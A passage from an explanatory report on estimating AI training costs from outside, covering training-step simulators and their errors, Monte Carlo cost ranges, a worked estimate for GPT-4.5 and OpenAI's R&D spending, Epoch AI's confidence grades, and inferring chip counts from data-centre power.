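When a model's parameter and token counts are public, utilisation is usually the least certain number in the estimate. A training simulator is software that calculates utilisation by predicting how long a training step takes on a given cluster, without running the training. In one step, the model processes a batch of text and the training software updates the parameters once. Engineers mostly use simulators to compare ways of running a job before they pay for it. They have the training code, know which chips they will use and can time parts of the job in advance. An outsider has little of this, so published accuracy figures don't apply directly to estimates of someone else's costs.

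### How a simulator predicts the time per step

*vTrain* (Bang, Choi and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulator of the same name. Its main case is Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA. The model is a good example because its developers disclosed how they spread it across their chips.

The simulator first splits the model, which is too large for one chip's memory. Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer among several chips, usually in the same server because they constantly exchange results. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers. Data parallelism runs several copies of the split model, each on a different part of the batch. One plan for Megatron-Turing NLG divided each layer among 8 chips, cut the 105 layers into 35 stages of three, and ran 8 copies, using 8 × 35 × 8 = 2,240 chips.

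Next, the simulator lists every computation and message in the step, along with what each one has to wait for. A pipeline stage can't start on a piece of text until the previous stage has sent its results. The copies of the model can't update their parameters until they have added up the corrections each one calculated.

Each item on the list then gets a duration. For a computation, the simulator can divide the number of FLOP by the chip's peak speed and an assumed efficiency, or it can look up how long the same computation took on a real chip. For messages between servers, vTrain uses a formula from NVIDIA. When n chips add up their corrections and all receive the total:

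message time = (bytes ÷ bandwidth) × 2(n − 1) ÷ n

The factor of two arises because the data travel once to form the total and again to distribute it. One gigabyte shared among eight chips at 100 gigabytes per second takes 17.5 milliseconds.

Finally, the simulator schedules the operations. It keeps a clock for each chip and repeatedly takes an operation whose inputs are ready, moves that chip's clock forward by the operation's duration, and releases the operations that were waiting for it. When no operations remain, the step time is the latest time on any chip's clock. A chip can send messages while it computes, so a message lengthens the step only if the computation finishes first and the chip has to wait.

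Scheduling also accounts for the idle time in a pipeline. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG handles 240 sequences of text per step. If the sequences pass through the 35 stages one at a time, the last stage is idle for the first 34 turns and the first stage for the last 34. Every stage therefore works for 240 of the 274 turns and is idle for about 12% of the step. Together with slow messages and inefficient computations, this lowers the predicted utilisation to 43%.

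### From step time to cost

The number of steps is the number of training tokens divided by the tokens in each batch. The cost is then:

cost = steps × step time in seconds × chips × hourly price ÷ (3,600 × productive share)

The productive share is the fraction of paid time in which the cluster makes progress on training. Repairs, restarts from a saved copy and idle periods all reduce it, and a simulator of a single training step can't predict any of them.

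Bang and colleagues did this calculation for Megatron-Turing NLG with a productive share of 100%. Its 270 billion training tokens, at 3.9 million per batch, take about 68,000 steps. At a predicted 42.59 seconds per step, training takes 33.5 days on 2,240 Nvidia A100s and costs $9.01 million at $5 per GPU-hour. They then simulated other ways of splitting the model across chips and found one that uses 2,016 chips, with 12 copies of the model and 21 pipeline stages. Training would take two days longer but cost $8.62 million.

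The $0.39 million saving is small compared with the costs the calculation leaves out. A productive share of 90%, slightly lower than Meta reported for Llama 3.1, would add $1 million to the cost of the original plan.

It is also smaller than the simulator's own error, and Bang and colleagues couldn't afford to test either plan on thousands of chips. They did test the method on smaller models using 64, 256 and 512 chips, and the plan vTrain recommended was faster on the real cluster all three times, by 3% to 9%. An error that affects both plans equally cancels out when an engineer compares them, but it remains in the $9.01 million, which is the kind of number an outsider wants. In these tests, vTrain underestimated the step time all six times, by 6% to 26%. If that bias held for the larger model, the real cost would be roughly 6% to 35% higher than predicted, before any stoppages.

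### Formulas, measurements and combinations of the two

Simulators differ mainly in where their durations come from. Calculon, by Isaev and colleagues, is analytical, meaning it calculates every duration from formulas and hardware specifications. It needs no access to the chips and takes a few milliseconds per prediction. Bang and colleagues list its average error as 3.65%, based on eight measurements on a system with hundreds of GPUs.

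Training speed is hard to predict with a formula because chip makers' software switches between routines depending on the size of the matrices, so speed jumps at thresholds that outsiders can't see, as *Efficient Fine-Grained GPU Performance Modeling for Distributed Deep Learning of LLM* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) explains. Congestion on a real network is hard to put into a formula for similar reasons. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues instead timed individual operations on two supercomputers and fitted a statistical model to each type of operation. Their average error was 4.98% on A100s and 9.38% on the newer GH200s, for models of up to 20 billion parameters on up to 128 chips.

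vTrain is based on profiles, which are recorded timings of operations on a real chip. Language models repeat the same layer many times, so a few timings cover the whole model. Its average error was 8.37% over 1,440 measurements on eight A100s, and 14.73% over 116 measurements on 512 A100s. One cause is that messages took about 30% longer in real training than in the isolated tests that supplied the timings. On the larger cluster, slow servers also hold up the others, and messages from different groups of chips compete for the same switches. Bang and colleagues chose the network setting that gave the lowest error on their multi-server measurements, so 14.73% is probably a little flattering.

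Hybrid simulators combine timings with formulas or with a detailed model of the network. *Echo* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a single GPU to stand in for each chip in the cluster in turn and record the work that chip would have to do. A learned correction accounts for chips computing more slowly while they are also sending messages. On eight A100s, this slowdown made training steps 38% to 48% longer across four models, and most earlier simulators ignored it. Echo's error was 8% for a model the size of GPT-3 on 96 H800s, while two other simulators had errors of up to 25% and 37% on the same cluster. An appendix extends the tests to 256 A100s.

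SimAI, another hybrid, can simulate network traffic packet by packet, but this is slow. Feng and colleagues needed more than two hours to simulate one step on 128 GPUs with SimAI, compared with 83 seconds with Echo. SimAI's developers tested it with GPT-3 and LLaMA workloads on A100 and H100 clusters. The developers of a third hybrid, ASTRA-sim 2.0, compared its network model with message times on V100s, which doesn't test how accurately it predicts the time for a whole step. When Feng and colleagues ran ASTRA-sim on a common training workload, it overestimated computation time by more than 100%.

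| Simulator | Source of durations | Largest test with a stated error | Error in step time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculon | Formulas | Hundreds of GPUs, 8 measurements | 3.65% | Bang and colleagues |
| vTrain | Timings, with a formula between servers | 512 A100s | 14.73% | Bang and colleagues |
| Operator-level predictor | Statistical models of timings | Up to 128 A100s or GH200s | 4.98% or 9.38% | Zhang and colleagues |
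| Echo | Timings, formulas and a learned correction | 96 H800s | 8% | Feng and colleagues |

Readers can't rank these tools from the table, because each group tested its simulator on its own cluster and models. Calculon has the lowest error, but that figure comes from only eight measurements, and Echo's 8% comes from a single configuration. The test clusters are also much smaller than those used for frontier training. GPT-6 Astra used more than 100,000 chips, nearly 200 times as many as the largest cluster in the table. Echo can simulate 8,192 GPUs in under an hour and a half, but Feng and colleagues had no cluster of that size to check the result. Newer tools try to work with less hardware. PrismLLM, described in *A Few GPUs, A Whole Lotta Scale* (2026), emulates a large cluster by replaying its operations on a few real GPUs.

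### Testing two simulators on the same runs

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) built *LM-SimBench* to test different simulators against the same measurements. They trained models briefly on a cluster of Huawei's Ascend 910B3 chips and recorded the time per step, memory use, computations and messages. The dataset covers 23 model settings, each combining a model with a particular text length. The models come from ten families, including mixtures of experts. The dataset has 348 configurations across these settings, each a way of splitting a model across the chips so that it fits in memory.

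Their main error measure is the symmetric mean absolute percentage error. For each configuration it is:

error = 200% × |predicted − measured| ÷ (predicted + measured)

The benchmark averages this symmetric error over all test cases. Most of the other papers use the ordinary error, which divides the difference by the measured time alone. The two methods give nearly the same result for small errors but differ for large ones. If a step takes 112 seconds and the prediction is 74 seconds, the ordinary error is 34% and the symmetric error is 41%. The symmetric error can't exceed 200%. Neither measure shows whether the prediction was too high or too low, which matters a great deal to someone estimating a cost.

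The direct comparison of vTrain and Calculon used Qwen1.5-1.8B, a 1.8-billion-parameter model, on eight chips in one server. Dong and colleagues gave vTrain profiles from ten configurations of this model and tested it on ten others. Both simulators produced valid predictions for six of those. On these six, the error in predicted step time was 1.86% for vTrain and 8.88% for Calculon, which worked from formulas. Both correctly identified the fastest configuration and the top three. Calculon took 1.8 milliseconds per prediction and vTrain took 25.

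vTrain's result depended heavily on its profiles. In a separate test on eight fixed configurations, the error was 2.08% with ten profiles that varied all three ways of splitting the model, and 11.77% with six profiles that covered only extremes of tensor parallelism. The richer set was larger as well as more varied, so the test doesn't show which of the two mattered more. Either way, poor profiles left vTrain no more accurate than a simulator of the analytical kind.

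Calculon did worse outside the six shared cases. Its error was 15.96% on the 13 configurations of the same model that it predicted would fit in memory, and it wrongly rejected seven others that had run without trouble. For a 32-billion-parameter model spread over several servers, it predicted 73.76 seconds per step when the real step took 112.22. Part of that error may have arisen because this version of Calculon couldn't represent the model's attention method and had to substitute an older one.

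The benchmark covers six configurations of one small model, which is weak evidence for ranking two simulators and far too little to support claims about frontier training. It is more useful for identifying which parts of a prediction are wrong.

### Accurate totals from inaccurate parts

Dong and colleagues also compared vTrain's intermediate results with their recordings. Its error was 11.60% for computation and 136.20% for non-overlapped communication, which is the time chips spend waiting for messages with no computation to do. A symmetric error of 136% means the simulated and recorded times differ by a factor of more than five. Dong and colleagues trace this error to vTrain treating messages as if they happened one after another, when many overlapped with computation in the real run.

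A simulator can overestimate the time a chip spends waiting for messages and still predict the total time of a training step correctly. Suppose a chip computes for 9 seconds and its messages take 10.5 seconds, of which 8.5 overlap with the computation. The chip waits for 2 seconds, so the step takes 11. A simulator that reports all 10.5 seconds as waiting time overestimates the wait by 425%. Its total can still be right if its scheduling stage lets the messages overlap with the computation, in which case only the reported breakdown is wrong. The total can also be right by accident, if another estimate is too low by the same amount. Dong and colleagues don't establish which of these explains vTrain's result.

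Errors that cancel on eight chips in one server may not cancel on thousands of chips, where messages travel further and communication takes up more of each step. A low error in total step time is therefore good evidence that a simulator is accurate for similar configurations of the same model on the same hardware, but weak evidence of its accuracy elsewhere. Calculon has a similar problem. Its error was 43% for individual matrix multiplications, nearly five times its error for whole steps in the shared test.

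### A simulation of a disclosed run

*MAD Max Beyond Single-Node* (2023) comes closest to testing cost estimation directly. It compares a simulator called MAD-Max with the published record of a large run, in which Meta trained the largest original LLaMA model (65 billion parameters) on 1.4 trillion tokens using 2,048 A100s. MAD-Max predicted 19.21 days of training, 8% less than the actual 20.83.

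The same comparison in GPU-hours gives a larger gap of 16%, with 863,397 predicted and 1,022,361 measured. But the prediction covers only 306,000 steps of about 4 million tokens each, or 1.2 or 1.3 trillion tokens in total, while the measured hours match the full 20.8 days. The 8% gap is probably the fairer figure.

Even so, an outsider shouldn't expect the same error. The researchers had recordings from LLaMA training runs and took the network's effective speed from measurements on real hardware. They also set the efficiency of the chips as an input, typically about 70% for computation on A100s. The comparison may not test stoppages at all, because Meta's days and GPU-hours agree to within 0.2%, which suggests that one was calculated from the other.

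A much simpler method estimates LLaMA's total GPU-hours about as accurately as the simulator, despite the simulator's extra detail. The rule of six gives 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Assuming a utilisation of 40% to 50%, an analyst would estimate between 0.98 and 1.22 million GPU-hours, which ranges from 5% too low to 19% too high. The simulator's prediction was 8% too low.

### What an outsider would have to guess

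Outsiders can't simulate GPT-6 Astra's training run because OpenAI hasn't published the model's number of parameters or layers. Even if those numbers leaked, outsiders would still lack most of the information that made simulations accurate in the published tests.

Profiles are the hardest to replace. An outsider can rent the right type of chip and time standard operations on it, but a frontier developer writes its own faster versions of those operations and keeps them private. The difference can be large even with public software. In Feng and colleagues' tests, two simulators that relied on standard operations had computation errors of 92% and 109% for a model trained with Megatron-LM, which uses customised ones.

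Estimates have another source of error when the developer withholds the chip type. Dong and colleagues ran two small models on both Nvidia V100s and Ascend chips. They then predicted each V100 time by multiplying the Ascend time by the typical ratio between the two, with errors of 22% and 23%. The predictions were off because the ratio varied with the configuration. For the smaller model, the V100s took from 0.7 to 1.6 times as long as the Ascend chips. These predictions started from real measurements of the same model, which an outsider wouldn't have.

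An outsider can estimate utilisation without knowing how the developer split the model across chips, by simulating many configurations and assuming that the real one was close to the best. A developer spending hundreds of millions of dollars has every reason to find a good configuration, and simulators are fairly good at finding one too. The choice can change utilisation enormously. In the search for Megatron-Turing NLG, one configuration with about 27,000 chips reached only 17%, while the plan that vTrain recommended reached 45%. This method works only if the simulator supports the techniques the developer used. Echo, for example, doesn't yet support spreading a mixture of experts across chips.

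No simulator in this section predicts how much time a run loses to broken hardware. The loss could be 5% or 30%, depending on the particular cluster and the people running it, so estimating it requires a record of the run's failures.

The published errors for the simulators above cover only ordinary training steps, so they can't be assumed to apply to the reinforcement learning part of a 2026 model's cost. Bang and colleagues point out that vTrain can work out the order of operations in advance because training text has a fixed length, whereas the length of text that a model generates, as it does in reinforcement learning, isn't known until generation ends.

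All these errors are small compared with the uncertainty about the inputs. If nobody knows how many tokens the model processed or how long the run lasted, reducing the error in step time from 15% to 2% would barely narrow Cottier and colleagues' range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate.

### A lower limit on GPU-hours

Simulation is more useful to outsiders for setting a lower limit on cost than for estimating the actual cost. The real run is unlikely to have achieved much higher utilisation than the best configuration a simulator can find, so that configuration's utilisation gives a minimum number of GPU-hours.

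The earlier hypothetical model with 200 billion parameters needs about 17.5 million GPU-hours at 40% utilisation and would need 7 million at 100%. If the best simulated configuration reaches 50%, the minimum rises to 14 million, or about 12 million after allowing for a simulator error of 15%. A developer who claimed to have trained this model in 10 million GPU-hours would need 70% utilisation, so the claim would be suspect. A claim of 20 million would imply 35%, which is ordinary.

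Epoch AI has built an interactive tool that plots the highest utilisation a training run of a given size could reach if the developer distributed the work as efficiently as possible. Users can also apply it to past hardware, for example to find how large a model someone could have trained on the gaming GPUs of 2012 with an unlimited budget.

The lower limit depends on the assumptions behind it. Simulators tend to predict steps that are too short because they leave out slow servers and congestion, and this error is safe for a lower limit. But ASTRA-sim's overestimate of computation shows that the error can go the other way, and a limit based on it would wrongly cast doubt on an honest developer. The analyst should therefore use fast timings, assume full network bandwidth and leave out stoppages. Numerical precision matters even more, because a developer who did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit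 could honestly report a figure below a limit that assumes 16-bit.

A minimum of this kind can expose a claim that is too low, such as DeepSeek's suspiciously cheap training run, the best-known candidate, but not one that is too high. A developer that reports twice the minimum may have had an inefficient cluster, a month of hardware failures or extra runs in the total, and a simulator's output doesn't distinguish between these causes.

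## Replacing missing inputs with ranges

For a closed model, most of the inputs to the cost formulas are missing. An outsider can still estimate the cost by choosing a low and a high value for each missing input and calculating the resulting range. Choosing those values requires most of the judgement, and many of them come from other companies' models.

### Substitutes for each missing input

An analyst who doesn't know a model's active parameter and token counts can use those of a disclosed model of similar quality, but this is risky. DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B came out five months apart with similar token counts and broadly similar abilities, but V3 has only an eleventh as many active parameters. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of AI models, describes how to avoid this problem by estimating FLOP from chip time or benchmark scores.

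The chip-time method usually requires a few guesses. For ImageGPT, an image model from 2020, OpenAI disclosed that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days (days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip). Epoch AI assumed that utilisation was 30% and that a large company in 2020 would have used 16-bit arithmetic, which gives a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The resulting estimate is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, but it would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP at 50% utilisation.

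Epoch AI treats 30–50% as the typical range of utilisation for large runs, and analysts adjust it for particular hardware. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) use 15–35% for two Chinese companies, because the H800 chip has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and links to other chips. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The middles of those two ranges differ threefold, and so would the estimated cost of the same reinforcement learning.

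If the number format is missing, Epoch AI often guesses it from the date, for example 32-bit for most models before 2019. A wrong guess can change the compute estimate a lot. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for one week on one V100, but its developers didn't report the format or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units, and those two unknowns alone could change the estimate fourfold. An analyst who knows the chip-hours can calculate a cost without knowing the format or utilisation, which only matter for converting between FLOP and chip-hours.

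Post-training has the widest ranges. In a study of OpenAI's 2024 compute spending, Epoch AI assumed that training the company's first reasoning models took 1–30% of the compute used to train the models they were built on. For updates to GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model that year, it assumed 1–100%. Ranges like these go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute would grow from 1% of pre-training compute to 100% in eight months.

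To account for experiments and failed runs, analysts multiply the compute of the final run by a factor. Cottier and colleagues use a range of 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2, based on little evidence. The smaller versions of GPT-3 took 14% as much compute as the main one, and the developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. The upper end of 4 is a judgement about how many large experiments a developer might plausibly need.

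Estimates usually use a market price per GPU-hour. Epoch AI used $1.50 to $3 for an H100 in 2024, when the industry norm was about $2. OpenAI may have paid Microsoft, its main supplier and investor, a price outside that range.

### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Epoch AI used this relationship in a 2025 search for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For each benchmark, it fitted an S-shaped curve relating score to training compute, using models whose compute was known. For a model with unknown compute, it used each curve to estimate compute from the model's score, then took the median of the estimates.

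To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data and estimated their compute from the remaining models. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B was about a third too low. The worst listed estimate, for DeepSeek-V2, was 4.6 times the true value.

All the models listed in the test have disclosed compute, and none comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the error for those companies' models could be larger. The method also fails for reasoning models, which score higher partly because they use more compute while answering. Epoch AI didn't apply the method to these models, so it is of little use for the leading models of 2026.

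### How a Monte Carlo estimate works

Once each input has a range, a Monte Carlo estimate can combine them into a range for the cost. A computer draws a random value for each input from a stated distribution, calculates the cost, and repeats this thousands of times. It then sorts the costs. The middle one is the median, and the costs a tenth of the way from either end mark an 80% range. Denain and Wu used 50,000 draws. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses the same method to estimate the computing capacity of whole companies.

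The range for each input is still a judgement. Cottier and colleagues calculated three server-to-chip price ratios, all between 1.54 and 1.69, but gave the simulation a wider 90% range of 1.3 to 2.1 because three cases are unlikely to include the extremes. Their results were most sensitive to the price of the chips and the number of chip-hours, which they considered accurate to within a factor of three.

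The analyst also has to choose the shape of each distribution. Most use a lognormal distribution for prices, chip counts and durations, so the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. This rules out negative numbers and makes half the median just as likely as double the median. Cottier and colleagues used it for everything except depreciation and utilisation, for which they used an ordinary bell curve. Denain and Wu used the lognormal for utilisation too, but the choice makes little difference there. A range of 15–35% has a median of 25% on an ordinary bell curve and 23% on a lognormal one, so switching to the lognormal raises the median cost by about 9%.

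### GPT-4.5 by hand

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 without disclosing its training compute or cost. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP, so it worked from three inputs, each with an 80% range:

- 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and an outside estimate
- 90 to 165 days, because the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September
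- $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour

If the three inputs are lognormal and independent, the cost can be calculated without a simulation. Each input's median is the square root of the product of its low and high values, which gives about 63,000 chips, 122 days and $2.12 per GPU-hour. Running 63,000 chips for 122 days at 24 hours a day takes about 185 million GPU-hours, which at $2.12 each cost about $390 million.

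The uncertainty of each input is half the natural logarithm of its high value divided by its low value. Independent uncertainties combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

combined uncertainty = √(0.458² + 0.303² + 0.347²) = 0.65

Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of 0.65 gives 1.91. Dividing and multiplying the median by 1.91 gives an 80% range of about $205 million to $750 million. A 90% range, which Epoch uses in much of its other work, would be about $170 million to $900 million.

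| Input | 80% range | Uncertainty | Share of total variance | Cost range if this input were known to equal its median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of H100s | 40,000–100,000 | 0.458 | 50% | $250–620 million |
| Days | 90–165 | 0.303 | 22% | $220–700 million |
| Price per GPU-hour | $1.50–$3 | 0.347 | 28% | $230–680 million |

The number of chips contributes as much variance as the other two inputs together, so better evidence about the cluster's size would narrow the range most. Even with an exact count, the top of the range would still be 2.5 times the bottom.

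Multiplying all three low values gives about $130 million, and multiplying all three high values gives about $1.2 billion. The 80% range for the cost is narrower than this, because independent inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high. Under the assumptions above, the chance that the cost was below $130 million is about 1.4%.

The average cost is about $445 million, higher than the median because a lognormal distribution has a long upper tail. Using the midpoint of each range (70,000 chips, 127.5 days and $2.25) gives $482 million, nearly a quarter more than the median.

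The same inputs imply more training compute than the benchmark method does. At 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, 185 million H100-hours would produce about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In its 2025 search, Epoch AI listed GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a figure it labelled "low-precision" and apparently inferred from benchmark scores. For 185 million H100-hours to produce that figure, utilisation would have to be only 10%. Even the smallest cluster and the shortest run would produce 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 30% utilisation.

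The benchmark figure is probably the wrong one, because the benchmark method underestimates the compute of any model that scores badly for its size. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believes OpenAI found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

### How much of OpenAI's spending went on final runs

Epoch AI made the GPT-4.5 estimate to find out how much of OpenAI's spending on computing went into the models it released. It started from press reports that OpenAI's 2024 costs included $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving customers, and $1 billion for research computing, amortised over "multiple years". Epoch guessed that this meant two years, and therefore that OpenAI had spent $2 billion on research computing during 2024. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separated training from research, so Epoch combined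 them into about $5 billion of R&D compute.

Against this total it set the final runs of the models OpenAI released or announced between about April 2024 and March 2025, to allow for the delay between training and release. For models other than GPT-4.5 it used ranges of FLOP, again covering 80%:

- GPT-4o: 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵
- GPT-4o mini, a smaller version: 10²⁴ to 10²⁵
- Sora Turbo, a video generator: 10²⁴ to 10²⁶

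The final runs came to roughly $500 million, or 9.6% of R&D compute in Denain and Wu's later figures. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that. At 40% utilisation and $2 an hour, even the upper estimate for GPT-4o comes to only about $70 million.

The total depends on the guess about amortisation. If OpenAI spread research computing over four years instead of two, the same reasoning would give $4 billion of research spending, $7 billion of R&D compute and a final-run share of about 7%. Doubling the 2024 charge of $1 billion also assumes that OpenAI spent nothing on research computing in 2023, because under two-year amortisation the charge would normally include half of that year's spending. If OpenAI spent as much in 2023 as in 2024, R&D compute was $4 billion and the share was 12%.

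The spending figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so those for the last quarter are projections. Epoch AI checked the figures against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and against reports of large losses, which together suggest that the company spent well over $4 billion. This makes the total plausible but doesn't test how it was divided. Audited accounts could establish the total but might not show how much went into one model.

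The date cut-off is another weakness. If OpenAI trained a model in late 2024 and released it after March 2025, its cost is in the $5 billion but not among the final runs. This makes the share look smaller than it was.

Despite these problems, the finding that final runs made up well under half of the spending still holds, though the estimate of roughly 10% is much less certain. GPT-4.5 would account for 4% of the $5 billion at the low end of its 80% range, 15% at the high end, and 24% if all three inputs were at their high values.

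Denain and Wu repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax had spent $141 million over a year and Z.ai $216 million. Final runs made up 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost they could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, its share drops to 12.2%, although this is too low because the research spending on those models stays in the total.

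These results cast doubt on the multiplier of 1.2 to 4 for experiments and failed runs. Dividing total R&D spending by the cost of the final runs gives a multiplier of about 10 for OpenAI, 8 for Z.ai and 4.4 for MiniMax, all above the top of the range. The comparison is inexact because a company's R&D spending includes research for future models and synthetic data, while Cottier and colleagues' multiplier covers the development of a single model. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so the ratio in FLOP is probably smaller than the ratio in dollars. Still, multiplying the cost of GPT-4.5 by 2.2 to estimate OpenAI's R&D spending would give about $860 million, roughly a sixth of the reported total.

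### Why a range can be too narrow

A Monte Carlo estimate includes only the uncertainty that the analyst puts into it. For Grok 4, Epoch AI drew the rental price from a 90% range of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, but multiplied it by a single estimate of 246 million hours. The price range alone implies a cost of about $470 million to $540 million. The estimate of hours is based on vague statements from xAI and is far less certain than the price. If the true number of hours could be half or double the estimate, the cost could be anywhere from about $250 million to $1 billion.

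Ranges are also too narrow when an analyst treats related errors as independent. Suppose a company trained ten models of equal size, and the analyst draws a separate price between $1.50 and $3 for each. High prices for some models would cancel low prices for others, and the 80% range for the total would extend only about 11% on either side of the middle. But the analyst is unsure what the company pays for all its chips, so if the price is 41% above the middle for one model, it is 41% above for all ten. Denain and Wu avoid this by drawing one price and one utilisation each time and applying them to every model.

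For a single model, related errors can widen or narrow the range. If the three GPT-4.5 inputs were always wrong in the same direction, as could happen if they all came from one bad source, the 80% range would widen to the full $130 million to $1.2 billion. But if OpenAI had planned a fixed amount of training, a larger cluster would have finished sooner. If the number of chips and the number of days were perfectly negatively correlated, the range would narrow to about $270–570 million. The evidence for these two inputs is mostly separate, so treating them as independent is a reasonable compromise.

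Borrowed defaults have a similar weakness, because a range built on them reflects the models they came from. Cottier and colleagues, for instance, needed each run's start date to depreciate the chips. When a run's length was unknown, they assumed 33 days, the median in their data, but GPT-4.5 probably took three to five times as long.

The most serious errors come from assuming the wrong type of model. If an analyst treats a mixture of experts as a model that uses all its parameters for every token, all 50,000 draws contain the same mistake. More draws make the range smoother but don't correct the mistake.

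### The GPT-5 surprise

Analysts sometimes fill in a missing FLOP figure by extending a trend, but the result can be badly wrong, as it was for GPT-5. OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered version of GPT. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the trend implied about 2 × 10²⁷ for GPT-5. Transformer puts the expected figure at 10²⁷ for pre-training alone.

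When OpenAI released the model in August 2025, Epoch AI concluded that it had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5. If GPT-4.5 took about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as estimated from its cluster, then even the lower version of the forecast was at least about four times too high. OpenAI hasn't confirmed Epoch AI's conclusion, which is itself an estimate.

The trend broke because post-training became a better use of compute. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made extra post-training so effective that, by Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training would now need $20 million of pre-training and the same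 $2 million of post-training. OpenAI also faced pressure from competitors, and applying the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken more time, data and experiments than it could spare.

An analyst could also have gone wrong by using the trend for the largest training runs to estimate compute for the best-performing models, which were often not the largest. According to Epoch AI, compute for the largest runs had been growing fivefold a year, which would be more than fiftyfold in two and a half years. But most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute.

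Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

It would also have been a mistake to assume that training runs would keep shrinking. In the same article, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5, because developers would soon run out of easy gains from post-training. OpenAI later described GPT-6 Astra's training run as its largest yet, which fits the prediction, although the company didn't give a figure in FLOP.

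### How Epoch grades its confidence

Epoch AI assigns each entry in its database one of three confidence grades, which it later redefined as 90% intervals, according to its *Changelog*. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 of the recorded value, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31. A single grade covers training compute, parameters and dataset size, and is based on whichever is least certain.

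An entry counts as Confident if the developer reported the values or if the only guess is an ordinary one, such as assuming utilisation between 30% and 50%. Further ambiguity, such as MedBERT's missing number format, can lower the rating to Likely. Estimates that rest almost entirely on plausible ranges for the hardware and training time are usually Speculative, and Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example.

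Taken literally, that grade puts GPT-4's compute between 7 × 10²³ and 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, from about twice GPT-3's compute to more than Grok 4's. Cottier and colleagues, most of them from the same institute, treat chip-hours as accurate to within a factor of three. The two ranges can't both be good 90% intervals for GPT-4. The grades are more useful for sorting entries by quality than for calculating the range of a particular cost.

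A 90% interval should contain the true value about nine times out of ten. Epoch AI explains how it assigns the grades but doesn't report how often later disclosures fell inside the corresponding intervals. This would be hard to measure because the companies whose models have the widest intervals are also the least likely to disclose the true values.

Two models with known costs offer a partial check. BLOOM cost about 1.5 times its amortised estimate and OPT-175B about 2.8 times, both within the range of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate that Cottier and colleagues give. But they already knew those costs when they published the range, and both are small models from 2022.

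Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That much compute would cost about $51 million on H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour. Dario Amodei has said that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". The agreement is encouraging but loose, since his description could fit anything from $20 million to $90 million.

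## Evidence from electricity, buildings and chip sales

The least certain input in the GPT-4.5 estimate was the number of chips, and part of the evidence for that number came from satellite images of a building site in Arizona. Large numbers of AI chips are hard to hide because they need as much electricity as a city and rows of cooling machines outside the building, and because they come from a few manufacturers that report their revenue. Outsiders can use this evidence to estimate a company's computing capacity, even if the company publishes nothing about its models. That capacity limits how much computing any one training run could have used.

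### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

Facility power is everything a data centre can draw, including power for cooling and lighting. IT power is the part that reaches the computers and the network. Facility power is typically about 1.3 times IT power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database uses a default of 1.2 for the largest operators, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. IT power gives the number of chips:

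chips = IT power ÷ (server power per chip × 1.14)

Server power per chip, including the chip's share of the server's other parts, is 1,275 watts for an H100 and 1,833 watts for a newer GB200 chip. The factor of 1.14 covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. H100-equivalents are based on the H100's peak 8-bit speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

A site with 130 megawatts of facility power would have about 100 megawatts of IT power, enough for 68,800 H100s. It could run only 47,900 GB200 chips, but each counts as 2.53 H100s, so the total would be about 121,000 H100-equivalents. The newer chips provide 76% more computing capacity for the same electricity, so an analyst needs to know which generation the site uses.

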